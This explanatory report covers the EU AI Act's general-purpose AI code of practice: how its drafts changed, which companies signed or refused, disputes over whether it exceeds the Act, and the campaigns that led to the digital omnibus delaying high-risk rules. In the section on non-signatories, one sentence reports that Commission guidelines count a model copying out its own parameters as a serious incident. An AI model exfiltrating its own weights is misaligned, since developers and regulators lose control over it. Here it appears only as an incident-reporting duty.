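The final chapter keeps outside evaluation, with some terms stricter than in the third draft and others looser. The grace period is gone. The example of an adequate search for evaluators is now a public call lasting 20 business days, up from two weeks, and evaluators who study a model after release must also get access to its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. But a company no longer has to give outsiders this access if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It can also hold back an evaluator's findings for up to 30 business days, up from 30 days.

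In both versions, the largest gap is that a company may release its model without a qualified evaluator if it searches for one and finds none. It must still take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Whistleblowers

In the second draft, the drafters restated duties from the EU's whistleblower directive, a 2019 law that protects people who report breaches of EU law at work. Some participants warned that a paraphrase might differ from the directive and cause confusion. The directive's rules on internal reporting channels also generally apply only to companies with at least 50 workers.

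In March, the drafters replaced this passage with a separate commitment. Signatories would promise not to retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office information about systemic risks, and would tell workers at least once a year about an AI Office mailbox for such reports, if one existed. The drafters called this requirement "modest" and based it on Article 55.

The final chapter has no such commitment. Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture", and the drafters list seven possible indicators of one. Two are telling workers each year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who inform the authorities. The wording is more detailed than before and names demotion, legal action and hostile working conditions as forms of retaliation. But a company can point to other indicators, such as staff surveys, so the change weakens the code. The directive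 still applies to companies in the EU.

The removal of the whistleblower protection commitment is the clearest cut that appears only in the final text, so the drafters may have decided on it before or after the US letter. In a statement published with the chapter, they admitted gaps in existing protections and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for anonymous whistleblower reports. They did not explain why they had dropped the commitment, though they mentioned "challenging legal constraints" on the chapter as a whole.

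### Public disclosure

Under the second draft, signatories had to publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with sensitive parts removed. The drafters acknowledged that this was already common in the industry, but in March they changed the commitment "to better align with the AI Act". Under the new version, companies had to publish information only where necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks.

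The final version requires companies to publish even less. Where publication is necessary, a summary of the framework and of each model report is enough, and companies need not publish a model report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer. The AI Office still receives the full documents, except what national security law requires a company to remove. Outside researchers, journalists and the public, however, cannot check a company's reasoning as well from a summary as they could from the full report.

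### Smaller companies

The third draft gave simpler rules to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which it defined as companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover under €50 million or a balance sheet under €43 million. For example, an SME could make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, while a larger company needed a committee. The final chapter also gave simpler rules to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the SME limits but are still fairly small. Both groups may give less detail in their model reports and may ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

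The relief for small companies weakens the text of the code, but it probably matters little for the most capable models. The drafters assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and few companies that can train a model with systemic risk are small. The relief would matter more if training became cheaper while the 10^25 FLOP threshold stayed in place, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years.

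### Where the final text became stricter

Some changes made the code stricter, against the general trend. Signatories had to keep records of serious incidents for 12 months under the second draft, 36 months under the third and five years under the final chapter. In March the drafters dropped a requirement to re-evaluate models every six months because it might create unnecessary work. In July they added a similar rule that a company must normally update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. They also restored a check on whether a company has followed its own framework, which they had removed after providers complained about paperwork.

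Other late changes gave companies more freedom. The third draft required every signatory to define at least one level of unacceptable risk for each of the four compulsory risks. The final chapter requires a level that the model has not yet reached, which need not be unacceptable. A company may still go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The drafters also dropped a minimum security standard taken from RAND, an American research organisation, and let companies set their own security goal. That goal must still include protection against hostile groups outside government, which the chapter describes as roughly ten skilled professionals with a budget of up to €1 million.

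### Complaints about the process

Companies argued throughout that the drafters were adding to the law. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential lobby paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The drafters accepted the argument on some points. Besides the change to publication, they removed a requirement to record how many users a model had, because the Act did not require it. They rejected the argument on other points, including outside evaluation.

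Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, published their report on 30 April 2025, five days after news of the US letter broke. From interviews with people involved and an analysis of lobby papers, they concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages", with more access to the drafting than the roughly 1,000 other participants, and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025).

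The drafters' own account supports part of this. They listed workshops for providers as a separate part of the process, and in their notes in the third draft they credited providers in particular with some changes, such as the lighter paperwork. But unequal access doesn't prove that access changed the text. According to the notes, the drafters also acted on requests to make the code stricter, such as by storing incident records for longer. There was also a legal reason to treat providers differently, since the Act provides for them to help draw up codes and gives civil society a supporting role. The report came out more than two months before the final text, so it could not cover the last changes.

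The Commission had also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other companies' models when it released the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

The European Writers' Council endorsed the report's criticism the same day in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), calling the process flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Rights holders had much at stake in the copyright section, which in the third draft relied heavily on "reasonable efforts". For example, signatories would make reasonable efforts to keep pirate websites out of their data collection and to find out whether data they got from others had been collected in line with websites' instructions to crawlers. The drafters specified that this did not mean checking copyright work by work.

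In June, the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They claimed that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

In the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. This is the most direct allegation about the last months of drafting, after the US letter, when outsiders had no new draft to examine.

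When the code came out on 10 July, its drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but called the Safety and Security chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Two of their critics, Benifei and Michael McNamara, co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on AI, welcomed the code as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about its implementation, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*.

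## Which companies refused to sign the code, and what does refusal change?

Meta refused to sign the code of practice, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. No Chinese provider is on the Commission's list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal duties as one that signs. However, it must find its own way to prove that it meets them, and the Commission has warned that companies that don't sign may face more questions and more testing of their models.

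### Who signed

The code has three chapters, and a provider can opt out of any of them. The table shows the main companies' positions in September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Company | Transparency chapter | Copyright chapter | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
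| xAI | Not signed | Not signed | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. It had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21, plus xAI. The Commission did not explain why, though a signatory may withdraw at any time. All the large companies that Euronews had named, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, were still on the list.

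Meta's Joel Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would not sign the draft as it then stood. On 18 July, eight days after the final version came out, he announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign that either, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The drafters had loosened several measures since February. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, thought providers had won concessions and so had no excuse not to uphold the code.

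Google shared some of Meta's objections but signed. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced the decision on 30 July and warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. He worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that would delay approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets. The US government had also raised copyright and trade secrets in its April letter.

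Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in July 2025 that the company would probably sign, and he welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. In July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency practices matched the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

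xAI supported the code's safety measures but called its copyright provisions overreach. It must therefore prove in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta's complaints were common in the industry. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected to the final code as soon as it came out, according to Piracy Monitor's *EU's AI Code of Practice includes transparency, copyright and security requirements*. Google and Amazon signed anyway, so dislike of the code alone does not explain Meta's refusal.

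Chinese companies that have not signed are still bound by the Act if they offer their models in the EU. Many of them release their models for anyone to download, and under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, first uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing it on the EU market. If a Chinese developer supplies its model only outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a company that builds the model into an EU product, such as a European software firm, becomes the provider and takes on the obligations under the Act.

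### Do the measures go beyond the Act?

Kaplan did not specify which measures he meant. The table lists those that best fit his complaint, next to the Act's own requirements.

| Subject | The Act | The code |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Not specified | Independent outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Publishing safety information | Not required | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where necessary to deal with systemic risks |
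| Reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Deadlines in days |
| Copyright in a model's output | Covered only by a general duty to have a copyright policy | Technical safeguards against infringing output |
| Complaints from rights holders | Not mentioned | A contact point and a complaints procedure |

Outside testing was one of the industry's main objections during the drafting, since Article 55 doesn't specify who must test a model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the access that signatories must give outside evaluators can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. Requiring that much access is a very broad reading of the word "evaluation". The best argument for requiring outside testing is that the Act calls for evaluation methods "reflecting the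 state of the art", and a company that relies only on its own tests may fall short of that if outside testing has become good practice.

The publication measure has less support in the Act. The Act makes providers publish only the summary of training content and treats what they give the authorities as confidential. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praised the code's public safety summaries because several companies had released no safety framework and many left safety evaluations out of their published documentation. This is a good reason to want the measure, but it does not show that the Act requires it.

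The copyright chapter is harder to judge. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) is based on Article 53's duty to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, "in particular" by respecting rights holders' reservations, and splits this duty into five measures. Some lawyers see no conflict between the chapter's rules on collecting data and the Act. For example, Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) described the commitment to copy only lawfully accessible web content as in line with Article 53.

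The measures on output and complaints go further. The final text, as quoted by COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, requires signatories to adopt "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" so that their models do not reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. Signatories must also forbid infringing uses in their terms and conditions and let rights holders complain about breaches of the chapter, according to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*. The words "in particular" in Article 53 mean that the policy it requires must cover more than reservations, so the policy could also cover output. The complaints procedure is more clearly an addition, because the Act lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office but does not mention rights holders.

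Other lawyers came closer to Meta's position. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, they argued that the copyright section had turned the code into a "quasi-regulatory framework". They pointed out that signatories must now exclude infringing websites, not just make reasonable efforts to avoid them. But the drafters also loosened the section. The same lawyers criticised the removal of a check on the source of data bought from others, which they thought could let unlawful content into training unnoticed. COMMUNIA noted that the final text also no longer contains a measure aimed at "memorisation", where a model stores parts of its training data.

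The core of the Safety and Security chapter follows the Act much more closely. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the chapter as mainly addressing Article 55's four duties. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that when the Commission found the code adequate on 1 August 2025, it tied the measures on incidents and cybersecurity to specific parts of Article 55, and those on documentation to an annex of the Act.

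Much of the chapter was also familiar to the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared each safety measure in the third draft with the policies that leading AI companies had already published. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This weakens the argument that the measures are impractical. It does not settle whether the code exceeds the Act, because companies may voluntarily do things the law does not require.

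The European Commission rejects the charge, writing in its questions and answers on the code that the code "does not impose obligations" and does not exceed the Act's scope. This is right in a strict sense, since nobody has to sign and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. But the Commission also suggests that companies that refuse the code compare their own measures with it, so the code influences what the Commission expects of all companies.

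Kaplan had a reasonable case that a few of the code's measures go beyond the Act's wording, especially those on publication and rights holders' complaints. But "far beyond" does not describe the code as a whole. The Transparency chapter, for example, mainly offers a form for recording documentation that the Act already requires. His objection also does not explain why Meta refused every chapter instead of signing only the chapters it accepted, as xAI did.

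### Does the code create legal uncertainty?

In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss found "a lack of clarity" about what the code requires companies to put in their safety frameworks, and suggested that the Commission might be hoping for the industry to reach a consensus. Signatories also accept that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), so a method that is adequate one year may be inadequate the next. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but signatories can decide whether to sign an updated version.

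Following the code also does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. Under the Commission's guidelines, only a harmonised standard creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company complies. The Commission can therefore still conclude that a signatory has not done enough. CSET described the code as giving signatories this presumption, which contradicts the guidelines.

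Most of the legal uncertainty comes from the Act's own undefined terms, so refusing to sign the code does not remove it. Lawyers cited by Digital Watch thought that non-signatories faced more uncertainty than signatories. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the European think tank interface, called the code "more or less a manual for compliance" that indicates how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

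A company could still prefer the Act's general wording, because it is easier to show that it missed a specific target it had promised to meet than that its protection was not "adequate". If Meta expected to disagree with the AI Office about particular measures, it had some reason not to promise them. This is a better argument for refusing than legal uncertainty, because refusing gives a company more freedom but also more uncertainty.

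### What changes for a company that refuses

Signing affects only how a provider proves that it meets its duties. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

The Commission has said it will treat signatories and non-signatories differently. For signatories, it will focus on checking whether they follow the code. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. The AI Office's first-year leniency towards signatories ended on 2 August 2026.

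Companies that do not sign must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act. In its answers to questions about signing, the European Commission suggested a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with those in the code. It also warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

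Signing may also reduce a fine, since the Commission can treat commitments a company has carried out under the code as a mitigating factor.

In practice, signatories and non-signatories differ less than these statements suggest. A company can follow most of the code without signing it and use that as its evidence of compliance. In November 2026 the Commission was also questioning two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents, according to Uuk. The digital omnibus removed the Commission's power to give the code general validity across the EU, which could have extended it to companies that refused to sign.

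Some of the Commission's detailed expectations apply whether or not a company signs the code. For example, its guidelines interpret the Act's duty to report serious incidents as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where someone steals a model's parameters or the model copies them out itself. Meta cannot avoid that interpretation by refusing to sign, although it could challenge it in court.

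Refusing to sign the code has little effect on a company's duties under the AI Act, as Meta's latest model shows. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder and said that it matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. This claim to match the most advanced models suggests that Muse Wonder is a systemic-risk model. If Meta offers it in the EU, it will probably have to meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55, even if it publishes the model's weights, because the exemption for open models does not cover systemic-risk models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, noted that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, and argued that this would decide Meta's duties under the Act.

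### Two companies compared

Suppose Company A has signed the code and Company B has not, and each releases a similar new systemic-risk model in the EU. Both must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 53. The table compares their positions on systemic risk.

| | Company A (signed) | Company B (did not sign) |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence for the AI Office | Its safety framework and a report on the model, as set out in the code | A report on its own measures and an explanation of why they meet the Act |
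| Testing | Outside evaluators, unless an exception applies | Its choice of testers, if it can show that the tests reflect the state of the art |
| Serious incidents | Reports within the code's deadlines | Reports "without undue delay" |
| Cybersecurity | Sets a security goal that meets the code's minimum, and shows how it will reach it | Shows that its protection is "adequate" |
| Public safety information | Publishes summaries where necessary | No specific duty to publish |
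| Fines | Up to the Act's maximum, but its commitments under the code may count in its favour | Up to the same maximum, with no such commitments to count in its favour |

The difference is clearest in testing. To test a model using only its own staff, Company A must show either that the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or that it looked for qualified outside evaluators and found none.

Company B can start with its own staff, without searching for outside evaluators. But if it follows the Commission's advice and writes a gap analysis, it will have to record that the code calls for outside evaluators and that it used none, and explain why its own tests were good enough. It might show, for example, that its testers worked independently of the team that built the model, had full access to the model and used the same methods as leading outside evaluators.

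If the AI Office accepts this explanation, Company B has met the same legal duty with more freedom over how it tests. If not, the AI Office can ask for more evidence, evaluate the model itself or require Company B to reduce the risk. It can take the same steps with Company A, but would usually first check whether Company A had done what it promised.

Refusing to sign the code would probably save Company B less paperwork than one might expect. If SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks, applies to Company B, the company will have to write and publish a document similar to the one the code requires anyway. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is based mainly on the code's Safety and Security chapter but also draws on SB 53 and common elements of companies' existing safety policies.

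## Who asked the EU to delay its AI rules, and how did it answer?

In 2025 several EU governments, trade associations and dozens of European chief executives asked the EU to postpone parts of the AI Act, a demand that became known as "stop the clock". The Commission refused in July, and the duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August as planned. By the autumn the demands concerned high-risk systems, and in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for those.

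### Where the phrase came from

The EU had already delayed two corporate sustainability laws. One makes companies report on their environmental and social impact, and the other makes them look for human rights and environmental abuses among their suppliers. The Commission wanted to cut both back, but that would take months of negotiation, and companies would meanwhile have to prepare for duties that the EU might soon drop, so it put the delay into a separate, short law.

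The Commission proposed the law on 26 February 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 14 April, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The law gave large companies that had not yet started reporting two more years, and gave the largest companies one more year before the supplier checks began. National Law Review's *EU Sustainability Omnibus* (2025) called the speed a record.

The episode showed that the EU could move dates already fixed in law in a matter of weeks. It also gave opponents of a delay reason to worry, because some companies that first gained a delay were later exempted from the reporting duty. When the EU finished rewriting the two laws in February 2026, it limited that duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover.

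### Governments' demands in June

By May 2025, press reports suggested that the Commission might also postpone parts of the AI Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Poland, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, brought the idea to the EU's telecoms ministers. Its note for their meeting on 6 June, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025), listed ideas collected from stakeholders. One was to apply the sustainability mechanism to technology laws if "compliance tools like standards are not available", and the note gave the AI Act as an example. Poland did not name the source of this idea, but in April it had invited industry associations, including the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, to a round table on simplification.

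National ministers disagreed about a delay. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy industry minister, wanted to postpone every part of the Act that had not yet started by two years, according to Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. That would have included the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to start eight weeks later. However, heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that he wanted to postpone only some of the remaining parts. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late. Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but said, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

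Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, wanted to "stop the clock" only if the tools for compliance were missing when the duties began, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. Those tools were technical standards for high-risk systems and the code of practice for general-purpose models. A change in the law would come too late for the August deadline, so Standerski suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not sue EU countries for failing to implement the Act. This would have done little for companies such as OpenAI or Mistral, because the Commission itself enforces the duties for general-purpose models.

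Later in June, Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson became the first head of government to call for a pause. He planned to raise it with other EU leaders in Brussels that week, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He had told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the Act to take effect "without there being common standards", a complaint that applies best to the high-risk rules. In July he wrote to Ursula von der Leyen asking for a grace period, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

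### The industry's demands and the July letter

Industry groups were more willing than most governments to include general-purpose models in a delay. The lobby group CCIA Europe (2025) told the Commission in June that companies still lacked the code of practice, the guidelines and the template for the summary of training data that they needed. On 26 June it asked EU leaders to pause the whole Act until the missing documents were ready, specifically mentioning the general-purpose rules due on 2 August. Helzer and Torres (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, supported the Polish proposal. On 30 June, dozens of European startups and investors asked for a pause, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025).

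The best-known demand was a 3 July open letter to von der Leyen and three of her commissioners. It had 46 signatories, according to AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025), including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published the text and has since added more names.

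The executives asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Under the original timetable, this would have moved the start of the general-purpose duties to August 2027 and the first high-risk duties to August 2028. They wanted the time for "reasonable implementation by companies" and for "further simplification of the new rules". Simplification went beyond a delay because it meant changing the duties before companies had to meet them.

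Most of the signatories ran companies that mainly use AI. Only a few ran companies that train general-purpose models, such as Mistral and the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The others had less to gain from a pause in the duties on those models, and it might have hurt some of them by delaying the information that Article 53 requires model providers to give them.

The letter also came only 30 days before the duties for general-purpose models would begin. The sustainability law had taken 47 days from proposal to final approval, and the Commission had not yet proposed any change to the AI Act.

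### The Commission's refusal

The Commission answered the next day at a press briefing, where its spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out a delay and said, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025) reported this as a rejection of pressure from companies and several EU countries.

Regnier said the Commission had to enforce the deadlines because the Parliament and the Council had written them into law. According to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he added that, within the existing law, the Commission was willing to discuss when signatories would have to start following the code of practice and planned a simplification package later in the year. He did not rule out a proposal to change the deadlines.

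The Commission had been openly considering such a proposal for a month. At the June meeting Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". In the week of the refusal she told Politico that she would decide by the end of August. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that her decision would be about the high-risk rules and would depend on the standards, while heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reported that she would consider a delay only if the code was not ready. The first account is more likely to be right, since a journalist at the briefing also said the decision depended on the standards.

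Regnier did not confirm a date for the decision, but he said the standards mattered mainly for the high-risk rules. Bertuzzi had reported in June that the Commission's internal talks about a delay covered only those rules. The Commission firmly refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models.

Some companies, including Google, had asked only for a grace period for the code. Regnier told Kroet that the Commission and the member states were considering the end of 2025 as the date for implementing it (*Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, 2025). The AI Office eventually gave signatories longer, treating them leniently until August 2026.

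### Narrower demands after August

Once the general-purpose duties had begun, the main demands for delay concerned only high-risk systems. On 16 September Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's plans, said the high-risk stage "should be paused until we better understand the drawbacks". He did not ask for a pause for general-purpose models, and said instead that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities" (Draghi, 2025, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*).

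More broadly, Draghi wanted authorities to judge models after the fact, by their "demonstrated risks". Applying this principle to Article 55 would weaken the systemic-risk duties.

Denmark took over the Council presidency in July. In a note of 23 September it confirmed that the high-risk standards were late and asked whether this justified a pause, but governments were still divided, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, defended a pause in October, asking, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" Under a milder Polish proposal, reported in CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*, national authorities would supervise high-risk systems from the original date but could not fine anyone for the first six to 12 months.

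At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, France joined Germany in supporting a one-year delay of the high-risk rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI, said that uncertainty about the Act was slowing innovation. Wildberger cited late standards, but also said he preferred to "first build the products" and then make sure they were safe (Armangau and Genovese, 2025, *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules*). The Commission published its own proposal on 19 November.

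| Date in 2025 | Who | General-purpose models | High-risk systems | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Poland | Only if the code was not ready | Only if standards were not ready | Not fixed |
| June | Czech Republic | Yes, by one account | Yes | Two years |
| June | Sweden | Not specified | Yes | Not fixed |
| June | CCIA Europe | Yes | Yes | Until the missing documents were ready |
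| 3 July | 46 business leaders | Yes | Yes | Two years |
| 16 September | Draghi | No | Yes | Until the drawbacks were clearer |
| October | Denmark | No | Yes | Not fixed |
| 18 November | France and Germany | No | Yes | One year |

### Could companies comply without standards?

Nearly everyone who wanted a delay argued that companies could not comply while standards or guidance were missing. This argument is strong when applied to high-risk systems, because the Act leaves the technical detail of their duties to harmonised standards. Without a standard, a company can still comply, but it has no presumption of conformity, so it has to work out what the law requires and defend its interpretation to a regulator.

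Small companies find this hardest because they have fewer lawyers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, said in an undated joint letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, that only 15 of the 45 standards needed for the Act existed and that nearly half would probably not be ready by August 2026. The Alliance asked for a delay of at least a year for high-risk duties and did not mention general-purpose models.

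The argument is much weaker for general-purpose models, whose providers rely on the code of practice rather than harmonised standards. The table compares the two under the original timetable, using the standards date that the journalist gave at the July briefing.

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Main tool for compliance | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
| Tool ready | Expected in summer 2026 | 10 July 2025 |
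| Duties begin | 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines possible | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Time between the tool and possible fines | A few weeks at most | Almost 13 months |

The complaint in the July letter was fair at the time. The code came out only 23 days before the duties became binding, so a company that launched a new model in August 2025 had little time to adapt its documents to the final text.

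But the largest providers were already partly prepared by July. They had taken part in the drafting, the third draft had been public since March, and many of its safety measures resembled what leading companies already did. Models already on the market had until August 2027. These facts could justify a grace period of some months, which the Commission was already discussing for the code, but not two years. The letter's main reason for including general-purpose models also disappeared a week later, when the code came out.

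### Who opposed a delay, and why

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine academics and other experts published EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and the other signatories included Amnesty International and BEUC, the European consumer organisation. They saw no credible evidence that a delay was needed and asked the Commission to carry out an impact assessment before proposing any change. They also feared that even "targeted changes" would grow, as they thought the sustainability proposals had.

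Companies have a large role in the committees that write the standards, and the signatories' sharpest argument was that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards that it now gave as a reason for delay. Standerski supported a conditional delay but shared part of this concern. He warned that postponing the rules could let companies slow down their work on the standards. He also warned that if the start date depended on the standards, it might never come, but if the EU just added six months, the standards might be no closer to finished when the time ran out. The final law used fixed dates.

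This is a good reason to avoid an open-ended pause but a less convincing one to refuse any delay. A small company with no one on the standards committees did not cause the problem but still has to comply. Some opponents of a pause accepted this. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* quoted an IAPP commentary that warned against giving in to American pressure but said that a few more months for high-risk duties "might even be imperative".

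Lawmakers and their staff worried more about the EU's credibility. Kai Zenner, chief of staff to Axel Voss, a German conservative who had helped negotiate the Act, told Andrews that Voss had warned at the time that the deadlines were too short. Zenner still wanted the EU to apply the Act as well as it could, because he thought the worst outcome would be appearing to give up its plans at the first opposition. According to IAPP, Michael McNamara, co-chair of the Parliament's working group on AI, found a delay acceptable but feared a long one would deprive the Act of the momentum it needed.

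Virkkunen told ministers in June that talk of a delay had already made companies less willing to engage with the rules. A company that expects a postponement has less reason to spend money on compliance, and if enough companies wait, their lack of preparation becomes another argument for postponing.

By November some members of the Parliament, including some from The Left and the liberal group Renew, were preparing to vote against the Commission's plan. Several told Armangau and Genovese anonymously that they feared reopening the Act would mainly benefit large American technology companies. They accused these companies of delaying compliance while spending more than ever on lobbying.

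## What did the digital omnibus postpone?

The digital omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months and gave companies four more months to mark the output of generative AI systems already on sale. It postponed no duties for general-purpose AI models. The Parliament and the Council took away one of the Commission's powers over the code of practice, but they widened the AI Office's authority and banned two more kinds of AI system.

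### From leaked draft to law

In early November 2025 the Financial Times and Reuters reported on an internal draft showing that the Commission was considering a one-year grace period, until August 2027, before authorities could fine companies for breaking some of the rules. This resembled the Polish idea of supervising high-risk systems from the original date but delaying the fines. Reuters also reported that companies would no longer have to register certain systems in the EU database.

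In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) of 19 November, the European Commission dropped the general grace period for fines and instead proposed delaying the high-risk duties themselves. It blamed late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities and testing bodies. It estimated that the changes would save businesses and administrations about €297 million to €433 million.

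The Commission did not carry out the impact assessment that EDRi and other groups had asked for in July. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no alternatives worth comparing. Many of the amendments are technical, but delaying the Act's main rules for high-risk systems by more than a year is a political choice, and the Commission could have compared several lengths of delay.

The Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The EU published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. The Council approved the omnibus more than seven months after it was proposed, compared with 47 days for the sustainability delay. The sustainability law contained little except new dates, whereas the omnibus made 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act and changed two other laws.

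The table compares the original dates with those in the proposal and in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law as adopted.

| Provision | Original date | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a Commission decision, 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after a Commission decision, 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
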